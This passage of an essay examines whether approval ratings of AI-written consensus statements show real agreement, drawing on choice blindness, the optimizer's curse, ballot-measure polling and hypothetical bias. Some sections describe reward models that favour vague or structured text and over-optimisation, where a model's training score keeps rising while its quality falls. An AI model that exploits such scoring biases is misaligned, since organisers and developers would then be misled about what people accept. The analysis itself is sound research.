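
Some people may notice a swap but not report it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils during such experiments and found signs that some had detected swaps they did not report. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found that people were less confident about swapped answers even when they didn't report a swap, and that their voting intentions did not change.

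A participant who notices a problem in a statement but lets it pass gives the same rating as one who has no objection to the text. For organizers who want to know whether anyone rejects the statement, this is hardly better than if the participant had missed the problem.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether people keep the reversed opinions. In two experiments, 140 and 232 people rated political proposals on a tablet and then went over four of their answers with a researcher. The software had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale, and participants corrected about half of the moved answers. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

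| Of the answers people had left uncorrected, the share now on the opposite side from the original | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes later | 73% | 67% |
| A week later | 41% | 47% |
| A week later, for answers the software had not moved | 12% | 17% |

People were already less sure of the answers they left uncorrected, so the table exaggerates the trick's effect. It's fairer to compare all the moved answers, corrected or not, with all the answers the software left alone, because the answers to be moved were chosen at random. On that comparison, opinions shifted by about 12 or 13 points out of 100 within minutes, and by about 5 points in one experiment and 7 in the other after a week. The effect is modest, but it lasted longer than the one in Taya, Gupta and colleagues' *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014),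 where preferences between faces shifted straight after a swap. Strandberg and colleagues report that those shifts had disappeared a week later.

Half of the participants also had to explain each answer, while the others only confirmed it. Among people who left uncorrected an answer the experimenters had moved, those who explained it shifted about 10 points further in the next few minutes. Adding a "Why do you agree?" box to a rating form would therefore collect useful reasons, but writing them might also strengthen agreement that was weak or mistaken.

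In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness in the kind of rating task that companies use to train AI systems. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. After some of the choices, they were shown the answer they had picked and asked to justify it. Four times per person, they were instead shown the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

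The 91 percent figure needs some care because participants saw only one answer on the page, and a swap counted as detected only if they wrote that it wasn't the answer they had chosen. Some awareness of the swaps was found in 40 percent of participants, and nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick afterwards. Many of the choices may also have reflected weak preferences, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, not much better than chance. People who barely prefer one answer to a question about Lucifer have little reason to remember which one they picked. A tenant would probably pay more attention if a draft reversed her opinion on evictions.

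Choice blindness experiments also deceive people by telling them that an altered answer is their own, whereas people who read a group statement know that it is a proposal and that they didn't write it. The closest parallel to choice blindness is the second round, when participants see a revised statement. If the machine's first draft exempted small landlords from a rent cap and the revision drops the exemption without notice, a landlord who liked the first draft may assume the exemption is still there. Marking the changes in the revision would be an easy precaution.

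### Better wording, good reasons or neither

An innocent explanation for much of this is that people write hurriedly and leave things out, so an AI may express their view better than they did, or give them a good reason to change it. When writers in the Röttger experiment preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, 52 percent of the time they said it was because it reflected their opinion better.

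They may often have been right, but there is evidence that they weren't right on average. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers, such as how confident they were, with what the writers had reported about themselves. The readers' impressions were less accurate when they had read the AI's paragraph. If the AI had only put the same opinion into better words, readers should have understood the writers at least as well as before. (This doesn't test whether the AI gave the writer's actual reasons. A paragraph could make someone sound too confident and still describe their reasons better than they had.)

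Persuasion is harder to rule out, and in many cases we shouldn't want to. If Priya reads that rent caps have helped tenants like her, checks that this is true, and moves from 60 to 80, she has been persuaded and the draft now matches her view. But if she is still at 60, the draft distorts her view, even if she likes the wording. Scanlon's standard is informed and unforced agreement, so it allows people to be persuaded by true and relevant reasons.

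Distortion and persuasion can be hard to separate in the data too. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 7,996 readers rated political proposals before and after reading a paragraph. The AI's paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than the human ones did. The AI had no significant advantage when its paragraph and the writer's own gave readers much the same impression, but a 2.9-point advantage when the impressions differed most. The researchers link the persuasive effect to distortion. But their measure of distortion counts any difference in readers' impressions, including greater clarity and more information, and the differences tended to be largest where the writer's own paragraph was weak, so readers may just have found the better arguments more convincing.

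A few changes to a trial would help to separate these explanations.

Before anyone sees a draft, organizers could ask each person about the points it is likely to cover, preferably some weeks ahead, as in the second autocomplete experiment. For the voting age, they might ask what the age should be, how sure the person is, and what would change their mind. After the rating, they would take the draft away and ask again. Suppose someone who wanted 18 approves a draft that calls for 16. If she still wants 18 afterwards, her approval is unreliable. If she now wants 16, the draft or the discussion has changed her mind, and organizers can ask her why. The drawback, which worried Jakesch and colleagues, is that people who have put an opinion on record may defend it, which would hide some real persuasion.

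**Varying the draft at random.** Organizers could run a split ballot, randomly showing each person one of two equally polished drafts, one in favour of 16 and one in favour of 18. If 85 percent approve the first and 82 percent approve the second, at least 67 percent of people would have approved either draft (0.85 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.67). Many of them may sincerely be able to live with either age, which would be a good sign that they don't reject the statement. But neither figure would be much evidence that the group wants that particular age. Organizers could also keep the position the same and vary the reasons. If people move as far towards a draft with poor reasons as towards one with good reasons, the reasons aren't what moved them.

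The writers in the Röttger experiment knew which paragraph was their own, and theirs was usually the rougher one. In a fairer test, an editor would tidy each person's paragraph without changing its content. After a delay, the person would see the edited paragraph next to the AI's draft, with neither labeled. Anyone who still preferred the AI's draft would be responding to more than its polish. The editor should probably be human, since Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that AI models alter a text's meaning even when told only to correct its grammar.

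**Planting an error.** How much an unedited draft tells you depends on how often people catch a mistake. Let *e* be the share of drafts that people edit, and *c* the chance that someone catches a misstatement of their view. If every edit corrects a misstatement, the share of unedited drafts that still contain one is

$$\frac{e(1-c)}{c(1-e)}$$

If 23 percent of statements are edited, as in the Röttger experiment, this comes to about 3 percent when people catch nine misstatements in ten, and about 30 percent when they catch only half. The true figures would be lower if many edits were only about style. Nobody knows *c* for group statements, and the choice blindness experiments were too different from that setting to provide an estimate. Organizers could estimate it in a practice round by adding a sentence that contradicts what the person wrote earlier, counting how many people object, and then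 telling everyone about the added sentence.

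## How choosing the best-rated draft inflates approval

Even if readers rated drafts only by the views they already held, the winning draft's score would still tend to be too high. Every rating or prediction contains some error, so a system that writes 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest rating selects partly for quality and partly for errors in a draft's favour.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if none of the estimates is biased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which here amounts to comparing the winning draft with the draft that is really best. The winner's score is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its error (score minus true value) is at least as large. If the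 scores are unbiased, the best draft's error averages zero, so the winner's error must average zero or more.

The best-rated draft may still be the right choice. Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is overestimating the chosen option. This matters mainly when someone reports the winner's approval rate, rather than just picking the better of two texts.

### A worked example

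Call a draft's acceptability *a*, and suppose its rating *x* is its acceptability plus an independent error *e*:

$$x = a + e$$

Across the drafts, acceptability follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and the errors follow one with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The ratings therefore have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *σ*²). If you pick the highest of *n* ratings, its expected lead over the average draft is

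$$\text{measured lead} = \kappa_n \sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where *κₙ* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for 4 drafts and 1.77 for 16. Only part of this lead is real, namely the share of the variation in ratings that comes from acceptability:

$$\text{true lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2} \times \text{measured lead}$$

With both standard deviations at 0.5 points and 16 drafts, the winner's measured lead over the average draft is about 1.25 points, and its true lead is about 0.62. If the average draft has an acceptability of 4.5 on a seven-point scale, the winner's measured acceptability is about 5.75, and its true acceptability is about 5.12.

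The difference looks larger as an approval rate. If individual ratings vary around a draft's average with a standard deviation of one point, and anything above 4.5 counts as approval, the winner's score implies about 89 percent approval, but its true approval rate is about 73 percent. The average draft would get 50 percent, so choosing the winner did find a better text.

The inflation is greatest when the drafts are all equally acceptable, because only luck then determines which one is rated highest. In Smith and Winkler's example with three equally good options, the estimate for the best-rated option exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. When the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the average excess falls to 0.54. (Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure from the 0.22 given in the original article.) Drafts that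 one model writes from the same five paragraphs may well be close to the worst case.

On the other hand, errors that affect every draft equally don't help any of them win. If a participant in a good mood rates everything half a point too high, the ranking stays the same. Acquiescence may work roughly like this, raising the reported approval rate without changing which draft comes first.

### Fresh ratings and what they leave in place

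You can remove the luck by choosing a draft with one set of ratings and reporting its approval from another. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect of reusing the same test for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. With 16 reused test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

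Those tests had correct answers, but raters play a similar role to the test questions. The Habermas Machine's raters have not seen the drafts before, so the reward model's lucky errors don't carry over into their ratings. But the same people then choose among the top few drafts. Suppose five people rate four equally acceptable drafts, and each rating has a random error of 0.7 points. The error in a five-person average is about 0.31 points, and picking the best of four inflates the winner's average by about 0.32. With 200 raters, the inflation would be only about 0.05. As long as people do the rating, luck therefore inflates the winner's rating modestly in small groups and negligibly in large assemblies. The matching step in *Generative Social Choice* inflated ratings in a similar way.

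An assembly could let half its members choose the draft and the other half rate it. That doesn't work for a statement written for five particular people, because five others would be rating a statement that wasn't written for them. The original five would have to rate it again later.

Fresh ratings don't remove errors that all the raters share. If most people give higher ratings to longer, smoother or vaguer texts whether or not they find the content more acceptable, a second group of raters will do the same. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the general problem: when options carry different biases, choosing the top one selects for bias as well as for luck. To include this in the example, add a term *b* for the part of a draft's rating that comes from a shared taste:

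$$x = a + b + e$$

If all three terms are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, each accounts for a third of the winner's lead:

| Number of drafts | Lead in the ratings used to choose | Lead in fresh ratings | Lead in acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 1.79 | 1.19 | 0.60 |

Half of the lead that survives a fresh vote is unrelated to acceptability, and this excess grows as the system writes more drafts. Recruiting more raters would only make the estimate of the excess more precise. Organizers have to check separately for each taste that raters share, as Tessler and colleagues did when they adjusted for length.

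What counts as error in these ratings isn't always obvious. A clearer text may deserve a higher rating because people understand what they are agreeing to. Raters' preference for smooth prose causes error only if someone treats the rating as evidence about the content.

### Predicted ratings in place of real ones

A reward model can have preferences that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of reward models and people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. When that feature was vagueness, the reward models chose the vague answer more often than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may have penalised vague claims less in the models' training data because such claims are harder to prove false.

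Real ratings would reveal much of that bias, but they might not reveal a preference for structure. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. A new group would probably choose similarly, although the structured answers may also have been better in other ways. The questions in the vagueness test were mostly about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly bad. People may be more forgiving of vagueness in a statement about rent control.

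A predictor can also look more accurate than it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports on an AI judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the true scores. When the judge picked the best of several answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Similarly, a reward model could learn that people agree more readily about playgrounds than about abortion, which would make its predictions look accurate without helping it choose between two drafts on abortion.

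Wu trained reward models on data with deliberately swapped labels. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about which answer people preferred. Using such a model to choose the best of up to 64 answers brought no improvement, as measured by a model trained on the original labels. The predicted score of the chosen answer still rose with every increase in the number of candidates. The best of 64 drafts would therefore get a high predicted rating from a model even if its predictions were unrelated to what people prefer.

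The predictor's most important error, when judging whether anyone rejects a statement, is missing an objection. Suppose a topic is so divisive that 95 percent of drafts would have an objector in the group. The predictor detects the objector in 80 percent of those drafts and never predicts one where there is none. Out of 32 drafts, about eight will appear to have no objector, but about six of those eight will have one. A draft that looks unanimous is therefore more likely than not to have an objector. Asking the five people to rate the chosen draft could reveal the missed objection, while generating more drafts would not.

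### Optimising harder

In the worked example, the true lead keeps growing as the system writes more drafts, but more slowly than the measured lead. With stronger selection, that growth can stop or reverse. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as a language model was optimised against a reward model, its quality first improved and then stalled or declined. AI researchers call this over-optimisation.

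*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a recent case in which researchers trained a model on medical questions and scored its answers with a checklist. At first, a separate measure of quality rose along with the training score, but it peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the training score kept rising to 72 percent.

Random error alone doesn't explain a decline, at least in the simple model here. Some feature must also raise the score while making the text worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that an imperfect score doesn't always lead to a decline, because the result depends on how the score's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

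Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested selection among up to 8,192 answers. They found that the best achievable improvement grew very slowly with the amount of preference data, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. They compare the process to choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback, which is close to the model used here. They treated a large reward model's scores as true quality, so the result doesn't show how people would have rated the answers.

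Picking the best of 16 or 32 drafts is mild selection by comparison, so a serious decline seems unlikely. The risk would be greater if developers trained the writing model itself to produce drafts that the reward model scores highly.

### Vague statements

Vagueness could raise approval while making a statement less useful. *Generative Social Choice* aims for statements that each express a whole viewpoint. It considers letting statements cover separate aspects of a viewpoint, with people's claims to representation spread across several of them, but concludes that this would produce "vague, inoffensive statements". The paper bases this conclusion on theoretical analysis and doesn't test it on people.

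In an experiment reported in *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), 44 students wrote policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A language model predicted how much each of 90 interviewees would support a policy, and the students whose policies had the most predicted support earned a $50 bonus. One group of students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while the other saw only how support was distributed.

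Predicted support rose from around 50 percent to roughly 70 to 75 percent in both groups. The students who couldn't hear any reasons wrote somewhat lower-quality policies (0.35 against 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1), though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. One of them described adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Ravi and colleagues report from their interviews that vague or emotional wording sometimes won more support.

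This suggests, but doesn't show, that vagueness raised support. The two groups' policies were about equally specific, and the clearest difference was that students who heard the reasons acknowledged opposing views more often. The support figures were also a language model's predictions, so students may have been exploiting the model's bias toward vague policies.

Psychologists have better evidence that people accept vague descriptions of *themselves*. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, Bertram Forer gave students a personality test and then what looked like individual results. Every student had received the same text, which included lines that could apply to almost anyone, such as one saying they had a great need for other people to like them. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. The tendency to accept such descriptions became known as the Barnum effect,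 after the showman P. T. Barnum.

A similar thing could happen with "We want a housing policy that protects tenants and treats landlords fairly." A tenant may read it as support for a rent cap and a landlord as opposition to one, and both may agree with it because each has supplied the details. But Forer's students thought an expert had described them personally, whereas people who rate a group statement know it is for everyone, so we can't infer the size of the effect from his result.

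Organizers could test how much approval depends on what a group said by showing its members a second statement, either a generic one or one written for another group on the same question. If 85 percent approve of their own group's statement and 80 percent approve of the other, little of the approval depends on what the group said. The statements may be vague, or the groups may want the same thing. To distinguish the two, organizers could ask people what each statement would allow. If tenants and landlords both approve of a housing statement but disagree about whether it permits a rent cap, they approved it with different policies in mind.

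### Vagueness as compromise

Vagueness can also be a reasonable way to settle a disagreement. The United States Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments" without listing them, so people who disagree about particular punishments can still accept the rule and leave the hard cases to the courts. A text that named a number would misrepresent a group that agrees only on a direction. A broad statement may also be enough if it is only meant to open a discussion.

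This is a good defence when people know they are leaving something open and accept whoever will fill it in, but it is much weaker when each of them thinks the statement already says what they want.

The problem appears when someone has to act on the statement. Suppose 90 out of 100 residents approve of the sentence "Landlords may raise rents by a reasonable amount each year." Forty of them have a limit of 3 percent in mind, 30 are thinking of 6 percent, and 20 mean whatever the market allows. If the council sets the limit at 3 percent, it can be sure of only 40 residents' approval for that policy. Some of the other 50 may be able to live with it, but their ratings don't show that. The council made the difficult decision itself, so citing 90 percent approval for it would be misleading. The same applies to an AI company that trains a model on a popular principle such as "be fair to everyone",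 since the company or the model then has to decide what fairness requires.

A minimum standard of specificity would help with statements meant to guide decisions. Ravi and colleagues score a policy 0 for no clear stance, 1 for a general direction, 2 for a specific detail such as an amount, and 3 for several connected details. Organizers could require a score of at least 2 before comparing drafts by approval. The winning draft would probably get a lower rating than a vaguer one, but people would better understand what they were being asked to accept, and those who objected to a 3 percent limit would at least have seen it in the statement.

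## Stated approval compared with binding choices

People can rate even a specific statement highly when they would refuse to be bound by it. The Habermas Machine trials can't show how often this happens, because no group was bound by the statement it approved. The closest evidence comes from research on other topics, in which people said what they approved of and then voted on a law, paid real money, or considered buying the thing themselves.

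### Polls and ballot measures

Many US states let citizens vote directly on proposed laws. Jonathan Robinson, an analyst at the political data company Catalist, and the political scientists Christopher Warshaw and John Sides compared about 200 of these votes with poll results on similar subjects. Few polls ask the relevant question in the relevant state, so the researchers estimated opinion in each state with a statistical model that combines national polls with census data.

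Robinson told Grossmann (2022) in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* that the correlation between estimated support and the vote was between 0.6 and 0.7. Polls are therefore a fairly good guide to which proposals will do better. They are much worse at predicting the size of the majority when a proposal is very popular. In 2016 the model estimated that 86 percent of Nevadans supported background checks on gun buyers, but a measure requiring the checks got 50.4 percent of the vote.

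Popular conservative proposals, such as requiring a parent's consent before a minor can have an abortion, also received less support in votes than in polls. So did minimum wage increases, though they still passed. The gaps were smallest on issues that already divided people about evenly.

Some large poll majorities do hold up in binding votes. Lewitus (2023), in *2023 ballot initiatives show value of policy polls for legislators*, points to Maine, where 86 percent of voters backed a ban on foreign spending in elections, after a national survey had found 79 percent support. In Ohio, a measure protecting abortion rights got 57 percent, against 58 percent in a poll a month earlier. Of the two, only Maine is a real exception, because a 58 percent majority usually holds up.

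Statistics alone can explain part of the shrinkage. When two measures correlate imperfectly, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. If polls and votes both averaged 50 percent and had the same spread, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that proposals polling at 86 percent would get about 73 percent of the vote on average. That still leaves more than 20 points of the Nevada gap unexplained.

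In *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*, Morris (2021) compares the overall pattern to this kind of mean reversion and writes that polls also understated support for unpopular policies. If voters simply disliked change, unpopular proposals should have done even worse at the ballot box than in polls. But about 90 percent of the initiatives had majority support in the polls, which left few unpopular ones to check.

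### Why large majorities shrink

Robinson and his colleagues suspected status quo bias, a preference for an arrangement because it already exists. Poll respondents typically say whether a policy is a good idea, while voters on a ballot measure decide whether to change the law.

To test this, Robinson, Warshaw and Sides varied the wording of survey questions in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* In 2020 they asked some people whether they would support a government-run healthcare system, and others whether they would support "changing from the current system" to one. In 2022 they surveyed about 6,000 people on four subjects that had been on real ballots, including background checks. One version of each question used ordinary poll wording, another stressed the change, and a third copied the language of a ballot measure.

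They concluded that status quo bias probably explains some but not all of the gap. The wording didn't always move answers in the direction they expected, and on some subjects the ballot language reduced support as much as the version that stressed the change did. Robinson told Grossmann that the people who withdrew their support were mostly unsure or only weakly in favour.

In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues randomly varied the wording of five measures affecting the rights of minority groups. Status quo bias changed the vote by 5 to 8 percentage points, with the largest effect among the least informed. Even 8 points is less than a quarter of the Nevada gap.

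The bias can be stronger when people compare a new policy with one they think they already have. Lang, Weir and Pearson-Merkowitz (2021), in *Status quo bias and public policy*, surveyed 844 Rhode Island residents about a policy to cut carbon emissions. Those who believed the state would be joining for the first time were willing to pay $170 to join, while those who believed it already belonged were willing to pay $420 to stay. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* reports a similar result for a town layout that favours walking and cycling over driving. People who were told the layout was planned rated it lower than people who were told it was already in place.

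Mark Mellman, who polled for supporters of the Nevada measure, offers a different explanation in *Polls vs. initiative results*, where he blames the ballot language first. The poll question that Robinson cites was whether people supported background checks for all gun sales, including at gun shows and online. The ballot question was whether to amend chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes to prohibit certain transfers of firearms unless a federally licensed dealer first checked the recipient. When Mellman's firm tested several legal descriptions of one measure, support varied by 25 points.

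Mellman also blames the campaign. Opponents in Nevada told voters that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would become a crime, although the measure exempted such cases. Many Nevadans were also gun owners, Republicans or both, so some may have voted out of group loyalty. Mellman has an interest in defending polls, but the 25-point difference is hard to dismiss.

Experiments support the idea that campaigns favour the "no" side. In *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias*, Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz (2018) found that arguments against a measure produced more "no" votes, but arguments in favour did not produce more "yes" votes. They think this is because people give more weight to negative information, rather than because they vote "no" by default when they know little. WashU's *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass* reports that each extra $1 million spent against a measure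 was associated with 8 to 10 percent lower odds of passing. This figure may overstate the effect of spending, since opponents have more reason to spend against measures they think they can defeat.

Turnout explains a smaller part of the gap between polls and votes. Polls sample all adults, and Morris notes that those who vote tend to be slightly less liberal than the rest. That could explain why gun control did worse at the ballot box than in polls, but not why popular conservative measures did worse too.

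It matters which of these explanations is right, because a voter who learned from the campaign about a real flaw in the law was better informed when voting than when answering the poll, while one who believed the story about the niece was worse informed. Scanlon's standard of informed agreement would exclude the second voter's ballot. Robinson suspects that the fairest measure of opinion would be some average of the poll and the ballot result, rather than the ballot result alone.

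### Imagined and real payments

Economists have studied the same problem with money. To estimate how much people value something that has no market price, such as clean water in a lake, they often ask what people would pay for it. People tend to name higher amounts than they pay when researchers collect the money, a difference economists call hypothetical bias.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, gathered 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method for hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35. The mean was 2.60, but a few extreme results raised it, including one ratio of 25. People also exaggerated more when they stated larger amounts. The simplest model in the paper predicts that people who say they would pay $10 would actually pay almost that much, while people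 who say $32.50 would pay only about half.

Estimates from other reviews range from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 3.13, according to *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021). The low figure comes from *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt), which found an average bias of 21 percent.

The type of good seems to matter. Haghani and colleagues describe a pair of experiments by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, one about donations to a wildlife campaign and the other about a voucher for personal use. People exaggerated what they would pay for wildlife, but showed no significant bias for the voucher. The researchers' explanation is that people like to see themselves as good, and in a survey a generous answer is free. If that is right, the risk is greater for group statements than for most consumer research,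 because group statements are usually about what a society ought to do. (Real payments in an experiment may be too generous as well, since taking part can feel like contributing to a good cause.)

You can't apply these ratios directly to an approval rate. Suppose a proposal would cost each person $20, and everyone exaggerates what they would pay by 35 percent. Only people whose true limit is between about $15 and $20 would say "yes" in the survey but "no" in reality. The exaggeration hardly changes the percentage if most people would pay either $50 or nothing, but approval could be much lower in reality than in the survey if many people's limits are just under $20.

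Real stakes can also change choices that affect other people. In the experiments behind *What we say and what we do*, participants chose between money for themselves and sparing someone else pain. As the researchers expected, the money tempted people more when the choice was real. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* suggests that people are probably unaware that their judgements would differ, because someone calmly imagining a situation is bad at predicting how it will feel. An honest rater could therefore be wrong about what they would accept.

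### When people think their answer counts

Some economists think the contrast between hypothetical and real questions is misleading. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, prefer to ask whether people believe their answers could influence what happens. People who believe this and care about the result have a reason to answer a survey carefully, even if nobody is bound by it. Economic theory doesn't predict what other respondents will say.

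People who believe their answers count may still answer tactically instead of truthfully. According to Poe and Vossler, a person does best by voting honestly when the vote is a binding yes-or-no choice on a single proposal, everyone has to follow the result, and the vote doesn't affect which other proposals people are offered later.

Experimenters can check this in a laboratory by setting what a "yes" is worth to each person. In one experiment, everyone had to pay $5 if the majority voted "yes", and each person then received a sum the experimenters had set privately. Someone due to receive $7 should vote "yes", and someone due to receive $3 should vote "no". Across four studies of this kind, 556 of 603 votes, or 92 percent, matched the voter's financial interest. Most of the other votes involved small amounts, and some may have reflected concern for other people. So even a well-designed binding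 vote will include a few votes that go against the voter's financial interest.

Rating several competing drafts doesn't meet these conditions. A final vote on the winning text would come closer to meeting them, especially if voting "no" meant keeping the current rule.

A referendum in Middleborough, Massachusetts, allowed an unusually direct test outside the laboratory. In November 2010, the town's voters decided whether to add a surcharge to their property tax, averaging about $21 a year, to pay for open space, recreation and protecting the water supply. For *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, Vossler and Watson (2013) had mailed registered voters a survey with the same proposal before most respondents knew there would be a referendum. The survey also asked how far respondents thought officials would take its results into account, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (definitely).

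| | People | Voted yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding referendum | 8,166 | 53.5% |
| Survey, everyone | 478 | 50.7% |
| Survey, those who thought it might have some influence | 370 | 57.4% |
| Survey, those who thought it would have none | 91 | 25.6% |

The survey as a whole slightly understated support compared with the referendum. Respondents who thought their answers would be ignored were far less favourable than the voters. Vossler and Watson conclude that the survey matches the referendum without these respondents, and that researchers should take account of whether people think a survey matters.

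The results for the town's six voting precincts support that conclusion better than the town-wide result does. Leaving out people who thought the survey had no influence reduced its average error across the precincts from about 6 points to about 4, but increased its error for the whole town from 2.9 points to 3.9.

Excluding people who expect to be ignored could also make approval look higher. In a survey about water conservation in North Carolina, Whitehead and Cockerill found that people's belief that their vote mattered was related to how they voted. Someone who dislikes a tax may also tend to think officials ignore surveys, or may say so to explain a "no". Excluding everyone who says this would then remove opponents. For a group statement, it could remove the people whose objections the organizers most need to hear.

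*Externally validating contingent valuation* (2003) reports that a survey in Corvallis, Oregon, about buying open space closely matched the referendum vote only if the researchers counted "undecided" as "no". Leaving out the undecided raised the estimate of what a household would pay from about $50 to $75. If the same holds for group statements, organizers should not assume that people who tick "neutral" would accept the result. In *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda*, Johnston and Joglekar (2005) studied another referendum, made the hypothetical and actual choices identical, and found no evidence of hypothetical bias.

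These are a few local votes, but the wider literature supports the same conclusion. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and found less hypothetical bias when researchers made people feel that their answers mattered, or asked a follow-up question about how certain they were. Researchers could easily add both to a trial of AI-written statements.

Stated approval in the Habermas Machine trials may have been too high or too low. The payment studies suggest it was too high, but in Middleborough, the people who expected no consequences approved least. Determining which would require comparing the ratings with answers to the same question asked with real consequences.

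### From a principle to its application

People may also agree with a general principle and then reject what seems to follow from it. In the classic study, published in 1960, James Prothro and Charles Grigg surveyed voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. At least nine in ten agreed with general statements, for example that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy and that a minority should be free to try to win majority support.

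Prothro and Grigg then asked about particular cases. About half of the voters said only well-informed people should be allowed to vote in a city referendum, and nearly four in five said only taxpayers should vote in a referendum about spending taxes. More than half would have barred a Communist from running for mayor. Voters in both cities would have approved a group statement of the general principles almost unanimously, but their approval would have shown very little about who they thought should be allowed to vote.

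The survey's wording probably exaggerates the contrast. People showed support for the general principles by agreeing with them, but on many of the particular cases they had to disagree to give the democratic answer. Someone inclined to agree with any statement would therefore have seemed to support democratic principles but reject them in many particular cases. That tendency is unlikely to account for all of a gap this large, though.

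People can also accept a principle and reject an application of it without being hypocritical. Someone may think that everyone should generally have an equal say, but that the people who pay for a swimming pool should decide whether to build it. The particular case brings in a second principle, which the general statement left out. This person's approval of the general statement could be sincere, but it came with unstated exceptions.

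In a more recent example, Mellman reports that 89 to 95 percent of Americans support labels on genetically modified food in polls, yet voters in Washington state defeated a ballot measure requiring them. Support was already down to between 45 and 66 percent in public polls that used wording similar to the ballot's. That drop came before anyone had cast a binding vote, so the vote being binding can't have caused it. The opposing campaign also argued that the measure exempted too many foods, which would have appealed to some people who wanted labels.

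A more detailed proposal gives people more to dislike. *All or Nothing* (2026) used three real ballot measures from 2022, each with several provisions, and varied how people gave their support. It found a negativity bias, strongest for the most complex and least polarized measure. With such a bias, someone who likes four parts of a proposal and dislikes one may reject the whole. An AI-written paragraph that covers five points faces the same risk if it becomes a rule.

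### A car that might sacrifice its owner

Researchers can find a gap between approval and acceptance even without a binding choice. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys about a driverless car that can't avoid killing someone. For example, the car might have to either hit ten pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger.

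In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many lives the sacrifice would save, and was only 23 percent when it would save one pedestrian. People still rated the sacrifice as moral on average when they imagined being in the car with a family member, though less so than when they imagined being in it alone.

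Respondents did not want to buy a car that minimised casualties. Their median likelihood of buying one was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. In another survey, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. They gave the self-sacrificing program a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 when asked what they would buy themselves.

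Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised casualties, but each person would be better off owning one that protected its own passengers. The usual remedy is a law that applies to everyone, but respondents' average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. Even for an algorithm that would save ten lives, average agreement was probably between 33 and 46 out of 100. In the last survey, the median likelihood of considering a driverless car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

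The researchers recruited Americans online for 25 cents each, and very few of these participants could have ridden in a driverless car by 2015. Bonnefon and colleagues say that these attitudes may not last. The purchase questions, like the moral ones, were hypothetical, so nobody in these studies refused a real car.

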